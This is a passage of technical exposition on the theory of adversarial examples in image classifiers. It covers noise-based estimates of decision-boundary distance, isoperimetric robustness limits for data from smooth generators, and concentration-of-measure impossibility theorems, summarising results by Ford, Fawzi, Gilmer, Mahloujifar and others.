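The relation also works in reverse, so that the error rate in noise gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary. Gaussian noise of size σ adds an independent normal number with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Its component along any fixed direction is then also normal with standard deviation σ. If a flat boundary is a distance Δ away, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most t. An error rate of ε in noise of size σ therefore puts the boundary at

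Δ = −σΦ⁻¹(ε).

The dimension does not appear in this formula, so with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away in any number of dimensions. But the length of the noise is about σ√d, which grows with the dimension. In three dimensions it is 0.17, shorter than the distance to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54, or 24 times that distance.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise size at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a multi-step attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, and its boundary was farther away than predicted.

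Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not surprisingly close, given how often networks misclassify noisy images. This is convincing, but the error rate in noise and the distance to the boundary are two measurements of the same boundary, so neither explains why the boundary is where it is. A complete account must still explain why networks misclassify 1% of noisy images that people can recognise easily.

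The formula is also an approximation for clean images, and a curved boundary can break it in either direction. Suppose a classifier is right inside a sphere of radius 5.54 around a CIFAR-10 image and wrong outside it. With σ = 0.1, it misclassifies about half of the noisy copies. A flat boundary with that error rate would pass through the image, but here the nearest error is 5.54 away. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality rules out such exceptions when we measure distance from the noisy copies instead, because a flat boundary is then the most robust one possible for a given error rate. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to that limit.

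A picture of a panda shows the opposite failure. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, that rate would put it about 0.25 away. An attack aimed at the same class found an error at 0.19, fairly close to that estimate. But an attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the picture "indri", a kind of lemur. A good estimate for one class therefore does not give the distance to the nearest boundary.

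Very large noise can also take an image beyond the region where its nearest boundary is roughly flat. In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the adversarial changes had a length of about 1.6. Only about 5% of noisy copies with σ = 1 should cross a single flat boundary at that distance, but the network got 49% wrong. The network can also confuse a digit with any of nine other classes, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

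### Noise as a test of defences

If a defence moves a fairly flat boundary away from the images, the network should also make fewer errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues applied this check to several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had made it harder for an attack to calculate a useful direction, without making the networks more robust. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this test, which takes little compute, would have revealed their weakness before publication.

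A defence that works can also fail the check. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but classified only 78.2% of digits correctly in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes small changes but lets large ones flip a pixel from one to the other, so the boundary is far from flat.

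Training a network on noisy images does not make it reliable in noise either. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with σ = 0.15 noise. It reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

### How a classifier can pass a noise test and still be fragile

Passing a noise test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered noise spread evenly over a ball of radius s around an image. If a flat boundary is a distance Δ away, with Δ no greater than s, the probability that the noise crosses it is at most

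½(1 − Δ²/s²)^(d/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and random noise up to ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation, the probability that the noise changes the label is about one in ten million. For noise up to twice as long, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, too small for any feasible number of random trials to reveal the weakness.

This result and the finding that errors in noise reveal nearby boundaries involve different noise sizes, which explains why they seem to conflict. The probability shrinks exponentially with d only if s stays a fixed multiple of Δ. If s grows in proportion to √d·Δ, the probability stays roughly constant. Sutton and colleagues warn that noise with a fixed size per pixel has a Euclidean length that grows with √d. Ford and colleagues increased the noise until 1% of copies failed, so their noise was large enough to cross the boundary regularly.

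An error-free test with large random noise gives only a weak guarantee of robustness. Suppose we test 1,000 noisy copies of a 224 × 224 colour photograph and the label never changes. We can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. If the decision boundary is flat, this means it is at least 2.75σ from the photograph. The noise has a length of 388σ, so we have ruled out only perturbations shorter than 0.7% of the noise's length. To guarantee twice that distance, we would need to test more than 150 million copies without an error.

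Sutton and colleagues also showed how a gap between the classes can hide a classifier's weakness to adversarial perturbations when it is tested with random noise. In one of their models, each class fills half of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and the two flat faces point towards each other with the boundary between them. If the faces touch, a typical point is about 1/√d from the boundary. Random noise of length 1 moves the point about that far towards or away from the boundary, so it changes the label of about a quarter of the points, however large d is. With a fixed gap between the faces, the noise becomes less likely to cross the boundary as d grows, but an adversarial perturbation only slightly longer than half the gap still changes the label of almost every point.

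The gap makes the classifier more robust to both random noise and adversarial perturbations, but it improves robustness to noise so much more that a small gap can be mistaken for complete stability.

### Measurements on image networks

Sutton and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by training small convolutional networks to separate pairs of classes. They moved each correctly classified image along the direction in which the network's loss rose fastest, and recorded the shortest distance at which the label changed. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image whose label this attack had changed. The table gives the share of these test images for which at least one random perturbation changed the label, as a median over several pairs of classes.

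| Maximum length of the noise | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the adversarial change | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% |

On ImageNet, the attack fooled ResNet50 on 94.2% of images and VGG-19 on 97.1%, but random noise ten times as long changed the label of only 2.5% and 1.4% of these images.

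The experiments confirm that random noise is much weaker than an adversarial perturbation, but the theorem greatly overstates the difference for these networks. If the CIFAR-10 boundaries were flat and as far away as the attack indicated, random noise ten times as long as that distance would cross them about once in 70 million trials. With 2,000 trials per image, about three images in 100,000 would have changed label at least once, but 41% of the images did.

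The most likely reason is that the attack overestimated the distances. It follows a single straight line, and Sutton and colleagues note that it gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. In one of their examples, the attack needed a perturbation of length 1.94 to change the label of a cat, while 83 of 2,000 random perturbations of length 19.4 also changed it. By the flat-boundary formula, that error rate puts the boundary about 0.6 away, a third of the distance the attack found. Curvature could also explain part of the gap. In either case, noise tests on real networks detect nearby boundaries more often than the theorem suggests, provided the noise is large.

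Sutton and colleagues also added noise during training and found that it mainly reduced accuracy. When they trained a classifier to separate automobiles from birds, adding uniform noise of up to 0.5 per pixel lowered test accuracy from 96.65% to 92.05%. The attack's success rate on correctly classified images rose from 86% to 98%. Ford and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved adversarial robustness. The two teams used different networks and noise, and measured different things. Sutton and colleagues allowed perturbations up to a length of 5, so their percentages do not show whether the smallest successful perturbations became longer or shorter. The average length of successful perturbations on test images in the automobile and bird task fell from 1.35 to 0.65.

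All these results depend on how many dimensions the noise is spread over, which may be far fewer than the number of inputs. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that random, meaning-preserving changes to a prompt substantially reduced language models' performance. The paper attributes the apparent conflict with Sutton and colleagues to low effective dimension, because the models' internal features varied mainly along four or five directions for each task. With five dimensions, a typical random push has about 45% of its length along any given direction, so random noise is almost as dangerous as a chosen perturbation.

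## A limit for every classifier when data come from a smooth generator

Inputs can vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. In their NeurIPS paper, Fawzi and colleagues assume that a generator makes every image from k random numbers, where k can be as low as 100 for an image with thousands of pixel values. They derive a limit on robustness that depends on k and applies to linear classifiers, deep networks and even people.

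### From random numbers to images

The generator g turns a latent vector z, a list of k independent standard Gaussian numbers, into an image g(z) with d pixel values. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains such a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A classifier f that labels images also gives each latent vector z a label, f(g(z)).

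The paper distinguishes two kinds of robustness. The in-distribution robustness r_in(x) is the distance from an image x to the nearest image with a different label that the generator can make. The unconstrained robustness r_unc(x) is the distance to the nearest image of any kind with a different label. It is the same as Δ_adv(x), except that it allows any norm, and it is never larger than r_in(x).

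For example, suppose a generator turns one Gaussian number into a point on a circle of radius 1, and a classifier labels the right half of the plane blue and the left half red. The rightmost point of the circle is 1 away from the vertical boundary, so its unconstrained robustness is 1. The circle crosses that boundary only at its top and bottom, which are both √2 away from the rightmost point, so that point's in-distribution robustness is √2, or about 1.41.

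The generator must also be smooth, in the sense that

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂)

for all latent vectors z and z′. The increasing function ω, the generator's modulus of continuity, limits how much the image can change when the latent vector moves a given distance. In the simplest case ω(t) = Lt, where L is the Lipschitz constant. If L is 3, moving the latent vector by 0.5 changes the image by at most 1.5.

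### The isoperimetric inequality and the proof

Let Φ(t) again be the probability that a standard normal number is at most t. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell and, separately, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s, concerns any set A of latent vectors. If A has probability Φ(a), then the set of all points within a distance t of A has probability at least

Φ(a + t).

For half-spaces the inequality is an equality, and the number of dimensions does not appear in it.

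Let p_i be the share of generated images to which the classifier gives label i, and choose a_i so that Φ(a_i) = 1 − p_i. Theorem 1 of the NeurIPS paper is

P(r_in(x) ≤ η) ≥ Σ_i [Φ(a_i + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(a_i)],

where ω⁻¹(η) is the latent distance at which the smoothness condition allows an image to change by η. The proof has five steps.

1. Divide the latent space into regions B_i, one for each label. Region B_i has probability p_i.
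2. Take everything outside B_i. This set has probability Φ(a_i).
3. Widen the set by t = ω⁻¹(η). By the isoperimetric inequality it now has probability at least Φ(a_i + t), so the part of B_i that it has absorbed has probability at least Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i).
4. Each latent vector in the absorbed part is within t of one with a different label. By smoothness, their images are at most ω(t) = η apart, so the first image has an in-distribution robustness of at most η.
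5. Add up the absorbed parts. They do not overlap because each latent vector has only one label.

The result depends on the classifier only through the shares p_i. A constant classifier has a single share of 1, which makes the sum zero, so the theorem correctly places no limit on it.

### Smoothness, latent dimension and pixels

If no label covers more than half of the images, Fawzi and colleagues simplify the right-hand side to

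1 − √(π/2)·exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2).

For a generator with Lipschitz constant L and η = 2L, this bound means that, for any classifier, at least 83% of generated images are within a distance of 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. The full formula raises this to at least 95.4%.

Whether 2L is a small distance depends on how long the images are. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images to have the same average length as the latent vectors, which is just under √k. With k = 100 and L = 1, a perturbation of length 2L is about 20% of the average image length. With k = 10,000 and the same L, it is only 2%. For the circle, L is 2π, so 2L is about 12.6. No two points on the circle are more than 2 apart, so the theorem is true but useless there.

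A higher latent dimension does not by itself lower the limit. Suppose we lengthen each latent vector from 100 numbers to 400, but the new numbers don't affect the generator's output. The images and every classifier's robustness stay the same. The average latent length doubles to about 20, so rescaling must make the images twice as long, which also doubles L. The ratio of 2L to the average length therefore stays the same, and it falls only if L grows more slowly than √k, which can happen when each extra number adds its own variation to the images.

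The pixel count d does not appear in the limit because the isoperimetric step is done entirely in the latent space, but d can still affect L. A conference reviewer of the paper by Fawzi and colleagues found the claimed dependence on dimension unclear because enlarging the generated images makes L grow in proportion. However, the norms of the images grow at the same rate, so the limit relative to the image norm stays the same, as it does for linear classifiers.

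We can also measure robustness in the latent space itself, as the shortest move of z that changes the label. The limit then needs no smoothness assumption, and ω⁻¹(η) is simply the length of the move. With ten equally common labels, each a_i is 1.28. For the move to reach a different label from a quarter of latent vectors, we need

10 × [Φ(1.28 + t) − 0.9] = 0.25,

which gives t = 0.158. When k is 100, the average latent vector has a length of 9.97, so the limit on the 25th percentile is 0.016 of that length. This is the value in the paper's tables. With two equal classes it would be 0.032, and with a thousand about 0.008. Dividing the same space among more classes creates more borders, so a typical point is closer to one.

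### When the limit is exact

With two classes, Theorem 1 is exact if the classifier's boundary is flat in the latent space and image distances are as large as the smoothness condition allows. Fawzi and colleagues therefore suggest that robust classifiers should have flat boundaries in the latent space. This is compatible with the journal paper's support for flexible boundaries, because a boundary that is flat in the latent space can be very complicated in pixel space.

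Fawzi and colleagues contrast the flat boundary with a checkerboard, which cuts the latent space into cubes with sides of length 1 and gives neighbouring cubes opposite labels. At least 1 − (1 − t)^k of the latent vectors are then within t of the other label, for t up to ½. With k = 100 and t = 0.05, this lower bound is 99.4%, compared with 4% of latent vectors for a flat boundary through the origin. Here a higher latent dimension makes the classifier less robust, because each coordinate adds a direction in which a small change can cross into a neighbouring cube.

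With three or more classes, Theorem 1 cannot be exact, because every region would have to be a half-space and three half-spaces cannot divide a space without overlapping. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2022) uses a newer theorem, by Milman and Neeman, that gives the best division into equal classes when there are at most k + 1 of them. This division places one point for each class, with all the points equally far from each other and from the origin, and assigns every latent vector to the class of the closest point. With three classes, the regions meet at angles of 120 degrees. For small moves, about 10% more latent vectors are near a border than Theorem 1 guarantees, so the theorem is nearly exact in this case.

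Issenhuth and colleagues also trained a GAN on three classes of handwritten digits and found that its latent space had nearly this layout. This is because a continuous generator cannot jump from one digit to another, so it has to produce some images in between, and it produces the fewest when the borders between classes are as small as possible.

### Perturbations that leave the generator's range

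Any upper limit on r_in is also an upper limit on r_unc, the robustness to unconstrained perturbations. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a limit on r_unc that holds for every classifier can be lower than the one on r_in by at most a factor of two. From any classifier f, they construct a new one that replaces an image with the closest image the generator can make, then applies f.

Suppose that changing a generated image x to x′ alters the new classifier's decision. The replacement for x′ is at least as close to x′ as x is, because x is itself a generated image. The replacement is therefore at most 2‖x − x′‖ from x, and f gives it a different label. It follows that r_in(x) ≤ 2‖x − x′‖ for every such x′, so the new classifier has

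r_unc(x) ≥ ½r_in(x).

The two classifiers agree on all generated images, so this gain in robustness does not reduce accuracy on them. In practice, finding the closest generated image is a hard search problem, and if the generator cannot reproduce a real photograph, replacing the photograph with that image may lose important details.

### Perturbations that fool two classifiers

Theorem 3 concerns a single perturbation that changes the decisions of two classifiers at once. Suppose that they disagree on at most a share δ of generated images, as they must if each has a risk of at most δ/2. If every label's share plus δ is at most one half, then a shared perturbation of size at most η exists for at least

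1 − √(π/2)·exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) − 2δ

of the images. The proof widens the set of latent vectors to which *neither* classifier gives label i. From a nearby point that both classifiers label i, one move into this set changes both decisions. The term 2δ accounts for points on which the classifiers already disagree.

If two classifiers each have a risk of 2.5% and η = 2L, shared perturbations exist for at least 73% of images. Fawzi and colleagues see this as an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks, but it is only a partial one. An attacker normally finds a perturbation for one network and then tries it on another, whereas the theorem shows only that some perturbation fools both. Perturbations also transfer when they are far smaller than those the theorem covers.

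### Generators that only approximate real images

No trained generator reproduces real images exactly. Theorem 4 allows for this through δ, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the generated and the real images. If ω is concave, the average unconstrained robustness on *real* images is at most

ω(Σ_i [φ(a_i) − a_i p_i]) + δ,

where φ is the standard normal density. The sum is an upper limit on the average latent distance to another label. It is 0.80 for two equal classes and 0.47 for ten.

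To prove this, we pair each real image with a generated one so that the average distance within pairs is δ. If the generated image has a different label, moving to it is enough to change the label. Otherwise, we continue from the generated image to the nearest image with another label.

The theorem is useful only if δ is small compared with the distance between classes. Fawzi and colleagues did not report δ for their generators, so their numerical limits apply to generated images and not directly to real photographs.

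### House numbers and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues trained two GANs, each with a 100-dimensional latent space, one on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, and the other on CIFAR-10. To evaluate Theorem 1 for images they needed ω, which they estimated from 100 latent vectors. Around each vector, they used an optimiser to search for the latent move of a given length that changed the image most.

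They also relaxed the smoothness condition so that it could fail for some images. For example, with ten equal classes, a latent move of 0.5 is enough to change the label for at least 63% of latent vectors. A limit on the 25th percentile then holds even if the condition fails for up to 38% of images, so it can exclude the steepest parts of the generator. The image-space limits are still estimates, because the search can miss the largest change and 100 samples are few.

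The table gives the 25th percentile of robustness, the distance within which the classifier's decision changes for a quarter of the images. Distances are fractions of the average length of an image, or of a latent vector in the latent column.

| Classifier | Error rate | Latent space | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN: limit for any classifier** | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
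| Two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| **CIFAR-10: limit for any classifier** | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

In the latent space, the networks' robustness is about 40% of the limit on SVHN and between 15% and 23% of it on CIFAR-10. The isoperimetric inequality therefore gives a reasonable idea of how far a latent vector is from one that the network classifies differently.

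The limits in image space are much too high to explain the networks' weakness. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 0.10, but the network with adversarial training reaches only 0.0083 in-distribution and 0.0020 unconstrained, which are 12 and 50 times lower. The ordinary Wide ResNet's unconstrained robustness is 500 times lower than the limit. The true gaps may be larger, because the attack gives only an upper estimate of each distance. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that existing classifiers do not match the limit and present it as a baseline for measuring progress. They also suspect that it is too high, because the smoothness condition allows for the worst move at every point.

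On SVHN, the ratio between in-distribution and unconstrained robustness falls from 8 for LeNet to 2.2 for ResNet-101. Fawzi and colleagues connect this drop with their factor of two, which suggests that complex classifiers can close the gap. The CIFAR-10 results do not support a general trend. The ratio there is about 30 for an ordinary Wide ResNet and 4 for the same design with adversarial training, so how the network was trained matters more than its complexity.

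The factor of two also shows how much robustness could still improve. Putting the closest-image step in front of the ordinary Wide ResNet would give it an unconstrained robustness on generated images of at least half of 0.0059, or about 0.003. This is higher than the robustness of the network with adversarial training, and errors on those images would not increase.

### The argument about human vision

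Theorem 1 holds for any rule that assigns labels to images, including a person's judgement. If natural images came from a very smooth generator with many latent dimensions, small perturbations would change people's decisions too. Fawzi and colleagues therefore reason that if people are robust to all small perturbations, natural images cannot come from such a generator. They conclude that realistic generators should have few latent dimensions or be less smooth, for example by using a separate function for each class. With k = 100 there is no contradiction yet, because the limits on robustness are high enough for human vision to satisfy them.

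The premise that people resist all small perturbations is weaker than it seemed in 2018. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. Each image had 150,528 pixel values, and the largest perturbations had a Euclidean length of 30. Perturbations designed to fool an ordinary network hardly affected people, but when they were designed with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of human answers no longer matched the original category.

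They could also steer people towards a chosen category, which people picked 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise note that people may fail to recognise images altered with the help of robust networks, even with extra time.

A perturbation of 30 is about 15% of the length of the photographs, which is roughly 190 if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and have a root mean square of about 0.5. This is the same order of magnitude as the 10% limit for CIFAR-10, though the images and the measure differ. People may therefore be much closer to such a limit than ordinary networks are, and natural images could still come from a moderately smooth generator.

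Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, extend the argument to people without using a generator. They consider every possible n × n image and prove that, for all classes but one, a change of Euclidean length at most a constant times √n can alter the label of nearly every image in the class. The typical distance between two n × n images grows in proportion to n, so the change becomes small by comparison as n increases. But almost all possible images look like static, and a person's instability on static would tell us little about photographs.

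### Images between two classes

A classifier can change its decision without making an error. The same NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a face generator. Blending the latent vectors of two people produces a plausible face that could pass for either, so a classifier can reasonably change its decision after a small change. The reviewer argued that the theorem counts these ambiguous faces, whereas real test sets contain faces of actual people. If so, the limit might be unrelated to the weakness of neural networks.

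The simplest version of this objection, which averages two latent vectors, needs a correction. The average of two 100-dimensional latent vectors typically has a length of about 7, while a random latent vector has a length close to 10 and is almost never that short. Dividing the sum by √2 instead of 2 restores the normal length and makes the blend as typical as any other latent vector. The objection therefore stands if these blends really look ambiguous.

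The theorem's limit also applies to the true labels. If people could label every CIFAR-10-style image the generator makes, a quarter of the images would be within 0.10 of one with a different true label. A classifier that changed its decision at that distance might therefore be right. A change of 0.0002 is almost certainly too small to alter the true label, so a classifier that changes its decision at that distance is making an error, but the theorem does not explain errors at such short distances.

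Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, removed the ambiguity by counting only errors. They gave each class its own generator, so images of different classes no longer have to blend into each other. Let R_i be the classifier's risk on class i and L_i the Lipschitz constant of that class's generator. Applying the isoperimetric inequality to the latent vectors that the classifier gets wrong shows that at least

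Φ(Φ⁻¹(R_i) + ε/L_i)

of the class is within ε of an error, apart from a small allowance for places where the generator is steeper than L_i. With a risk of 5% and ε equal to L_i, this is 26%. A perfect classifier has no errors to widen, so the theorem places no limit on its robustness.

Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on generated digits and on BigGAN images of ten ImageNet classes. Networks trained for robustness had an accuracy of 82% to 83% on unperturbed BigGAN images. Under perturbations of length 2, their accuracy fell below 50%, while the theoretical limit was 81.8%. That limit applies to classifiers with an error rate of at least 15% in every class. Their accuracy is at most 85% before any perturbation, so the theorem accounts for a loss of only about three percentage points.

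The true limit is probably even less restrictive. Zhang and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants by trying 2,000 random moves around each latent vector. In 120 dimensions, random moves mostly miss the steepest direction, so the estimates are too low, as they acknowledge, which makes the calculated limit on accuracy too low as well. When they searched only for adversarial examples that the generators could make, the networks were much more robust and came closer to the limit. Most of the networks' weakness is therefore to images that the generators cannot make. Zhang and colleagues conclude that claims that adversarial examples are inevitable, including those of the NeurIPS paper, do not apply to real images.

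One of their criticisms goes too far. They trained a single GAN on all ten digits, estimated its Lipschitz constant at 27, and reported that the 2018 bound is vacuous for perturbations shorter than 3. This is true only of the simplified formulas, which can give negative probabilities. The full formula is positive whenever a classifier uses more than one label. With these values and ten equally likely classes, it implies that at least 18% of generated digits are within a distance of 3 of an input the classifier labels differently.

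A later paper, *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples* (Maeshima and Otsuka, 2024), does not assume a generator. It studies Gaussian-process classifiers, whose score for each input is a normal distribution instead of a single number. It proves an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds, which guarantees some robustness. The bound depends on the distance between the closest training points with different labels, and assumes that the other training points have little influence nearby.

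### Smooth generators and separate classes

A single smooth generator has trouble producing classes that are far apart. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, used the same isoperimetric inequality to calculate how steep it must be. Suppose that the data form two equally large Gaussian clusters, each with standard deviation σ in every direction, and that their centres are D apart. Any generator that reproduces them exactly has

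L ≥ σ·exp(D²/(8σ²)).

For D = 6σ this is 90σ, and for D = 10σ it is about 270,000σ. A perturbation of length 2L is then far longer than the distance between the clusters, so Theorem 1 gives no useful limit. If the clusters are disconnected, no Lipschitz generator can reproduce them. Fawzi and colleagues' condition allows generators that jump, because ω(0) can be greater than zero, but the theorem then gives no limit for perturbations smaller than the jump.

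Diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, can separate classes better. They start from noise and remove it over many steps, adding fresh noise along the way. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, they separated two clusters that GANs and similar models either blurred together or partly missed, although they did not always get the clusters' proportions right. A diffusion model is still a function of Gaussian numbers, so the theorem can apply to it. But the function computed by all the steps together is probably much steeper than the network used at each step, which would make the limit weak.

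Salmona and colleagues say it is an open question whether natural images form separate clusters. They take the success of GANs on photographs of faces as a possible sign that faces do not form separate clusters. This fits the reviewer's example, since there are plausible faces between any two people, but there may be no natural photographs between an airplane and a frog.

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) compared trained classifiers with the best possible one on the same data. They modelled faces and digits with mixtures of thin Gaussian patches and generated new images from these models. Because they knew the exact probability of every image in each class, they could calculate the most accurate classifier. In 15 datasets where all the patches were equally thin, this classifier was accurate and robust, and fooling it required visible changes to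 the image.

Convolutional networks trained on the same images were accurate but fragile in all 15 cases. For classifying faces as smiling or not, the average perturbation had a length of 3.14 for the optimal classifier, 2.23 for an RBF support vector machine trained on the same data, and 0.86 for the network. A limit that depends only on the data distribution applies to all three classifiers, so it cannot explain why the network was so much easier to fool.

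In other datasets, Richardson and Weiss added a much broader patch to each class, and the optimal classifier became fragile. The average perturbation needed to fool it fell from 3.3 to 0.9 when the task was to tell male from female faces. So the data can make even the best classifier unstable, but ordinary training can also produce an unstable classifier when the optimal one is stable.

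## Whether real data meet the assumptions of the impossibility theorems

Several other papers prove, without assuming a generator, that adversarial examples are unavoidable if the inputs are so spread out that nearly all of them lie close to any set of noticeable probability. Researchers have since tried to measure whether images are spread out in this way. The results suggest that images are not, or at least not enough for the theorems to explain why networks are so easy to fool.

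### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task in which a classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. The spheres are equally likely, and the points are spread evenly over each. The paper uses the error-region definition of an adversarial example, so robustness is the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest misclassified point on that sphere.

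Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by moving each point along its own sphere. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average only 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Isoperimetry explains why such rare errors can be so close. Among all error regions that cover a given share of a sphere, the one farthest from the other points on average is a cap around a pole. In high dimensions nearly all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface must reach almost that far. If the classifier mislabels a share R of the inner sphere, the average distance to an error is therefore at most about

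Φ⁻¹(1 − R)/√d.

For d = 500, the limit is 0.10 when the error rate R is 1% and 0.23 when R is one in ten million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and all came close to the limit for their error rate.

The theorem does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors. One of the three designs, a quadratic network whose boundary is an ellipsoid, learned to classify perfectly from 50 million points but not from one million. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that is nearly perfect with a modest amount of data. It works because two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. A distance threshold just above √2 therefore links the points of the inner sphere and leaves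 those of the outer sphere isolated.

The choice of definition matters here because the spheres are only 0.3 apart. Under the prediction-change definition, even a perfect classifier therefore has an average robustness of at most 0.15, which is less than the 0.18 that the network achieved along the sphere. The result is surprising because the errors lie on the *same* sphere as the original points.

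MNIST digits limit a classifier's robustness less than points on a sphere do. Gilmer and colleagues chose a half-space in the direction in which the digits vary most as a possible error region. It contained 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to it was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows a classifier with about the same error rate to be five times as robust. On a sphere, all half-spaces containing 1% of the points are equally far away on average, because the points vary equally in every direction.

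### Any concentrated distribution

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended this argument to every distribution with concentration of measure. They also used the error-region definition, and assumed that the classifier has some noticeable risk, such as 1%. Their proof widens the error region twice:

1. Widen the error region until it holds half of the probability. Concentration guarantees that this takes only a small distance. If it took a large one, the inputs still outside would form a set with at least half of the probability, and the error region would be too far from that set for its size.
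2. Widen the result again. It now starts with half of the probability, so a further small distance makes it cover nearly everything.

Almost every input is then close to an error. In many standard families of distributions, called normal Lévy families, the typical size of an input grows in proportion to d, while the distance needed to reach an error grows only in proportion to √d. These families include the uniform distribution on a sphere and, if we measure distance by the number of coordinates changed, all distributions with independent coordinates.

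For example, suppose an input has 10,000 independent coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a classifier has a risk of 1%. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* gives an inequality for sparse changes, which implies that for 99% of inputs, changing at most 304 coordinates, about 3% of them, is enough to reach an error.

The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question of whether images are concentrated to later work.

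### The unit cube

The main theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* also covers perfect classifiers. It uses the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's label for the altered input with the true label of the original.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image is a point in a d-dimensional cube of volume 1. The theorem assumes that each class has a probability density on this cube. Let U be the highest value of a class's density. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over a tenth of it has U = 10. If the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube, then at least a share

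1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

of the class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of an input with a different label. The printed theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the paper's own proof.

The proof has three steps.

1. Take d independent Gaussian numbers and apply Φ to each, which gives a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so this map is a very smooth generator.
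2. The inputs with other labels fill at least half of the cube. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, widening this set by ε leaves out a volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε).
3. Only inputs in the volume left out are safe. A class with peak density U can have at most U times that volume in probability there.

For U = 10 and ε = 1, at least 93% of the class is vulnerable, regardless of the number of pixels. A change of length 1 is small compared with the diagonal of the cube, which has length √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. The bound has the same formula in the ℓ∞ norm, so it is useless at the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel.

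The weak point is step 3. At ε = 1 the bound falls to zero once U reaches 145, and in high dimensions a class needs very little structure to exceed that. Suppose that a class is spread evenly over a box in which each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values covers 99.8% of its range. The box has a volume of 0.998^3072, so U is about 470 and the bound is already empty at ε = 1. In general it stays empty until ε is about

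√(ln U / π).

For the 99.8% box, this distance is still short, a little over 1. But if each pixel value covers half of its range, U is 2^3072 and the bound is vacuous until ε reaches 26. The diagonal of that smaller box is only 27.7, so the theorem gives almost no information about it.

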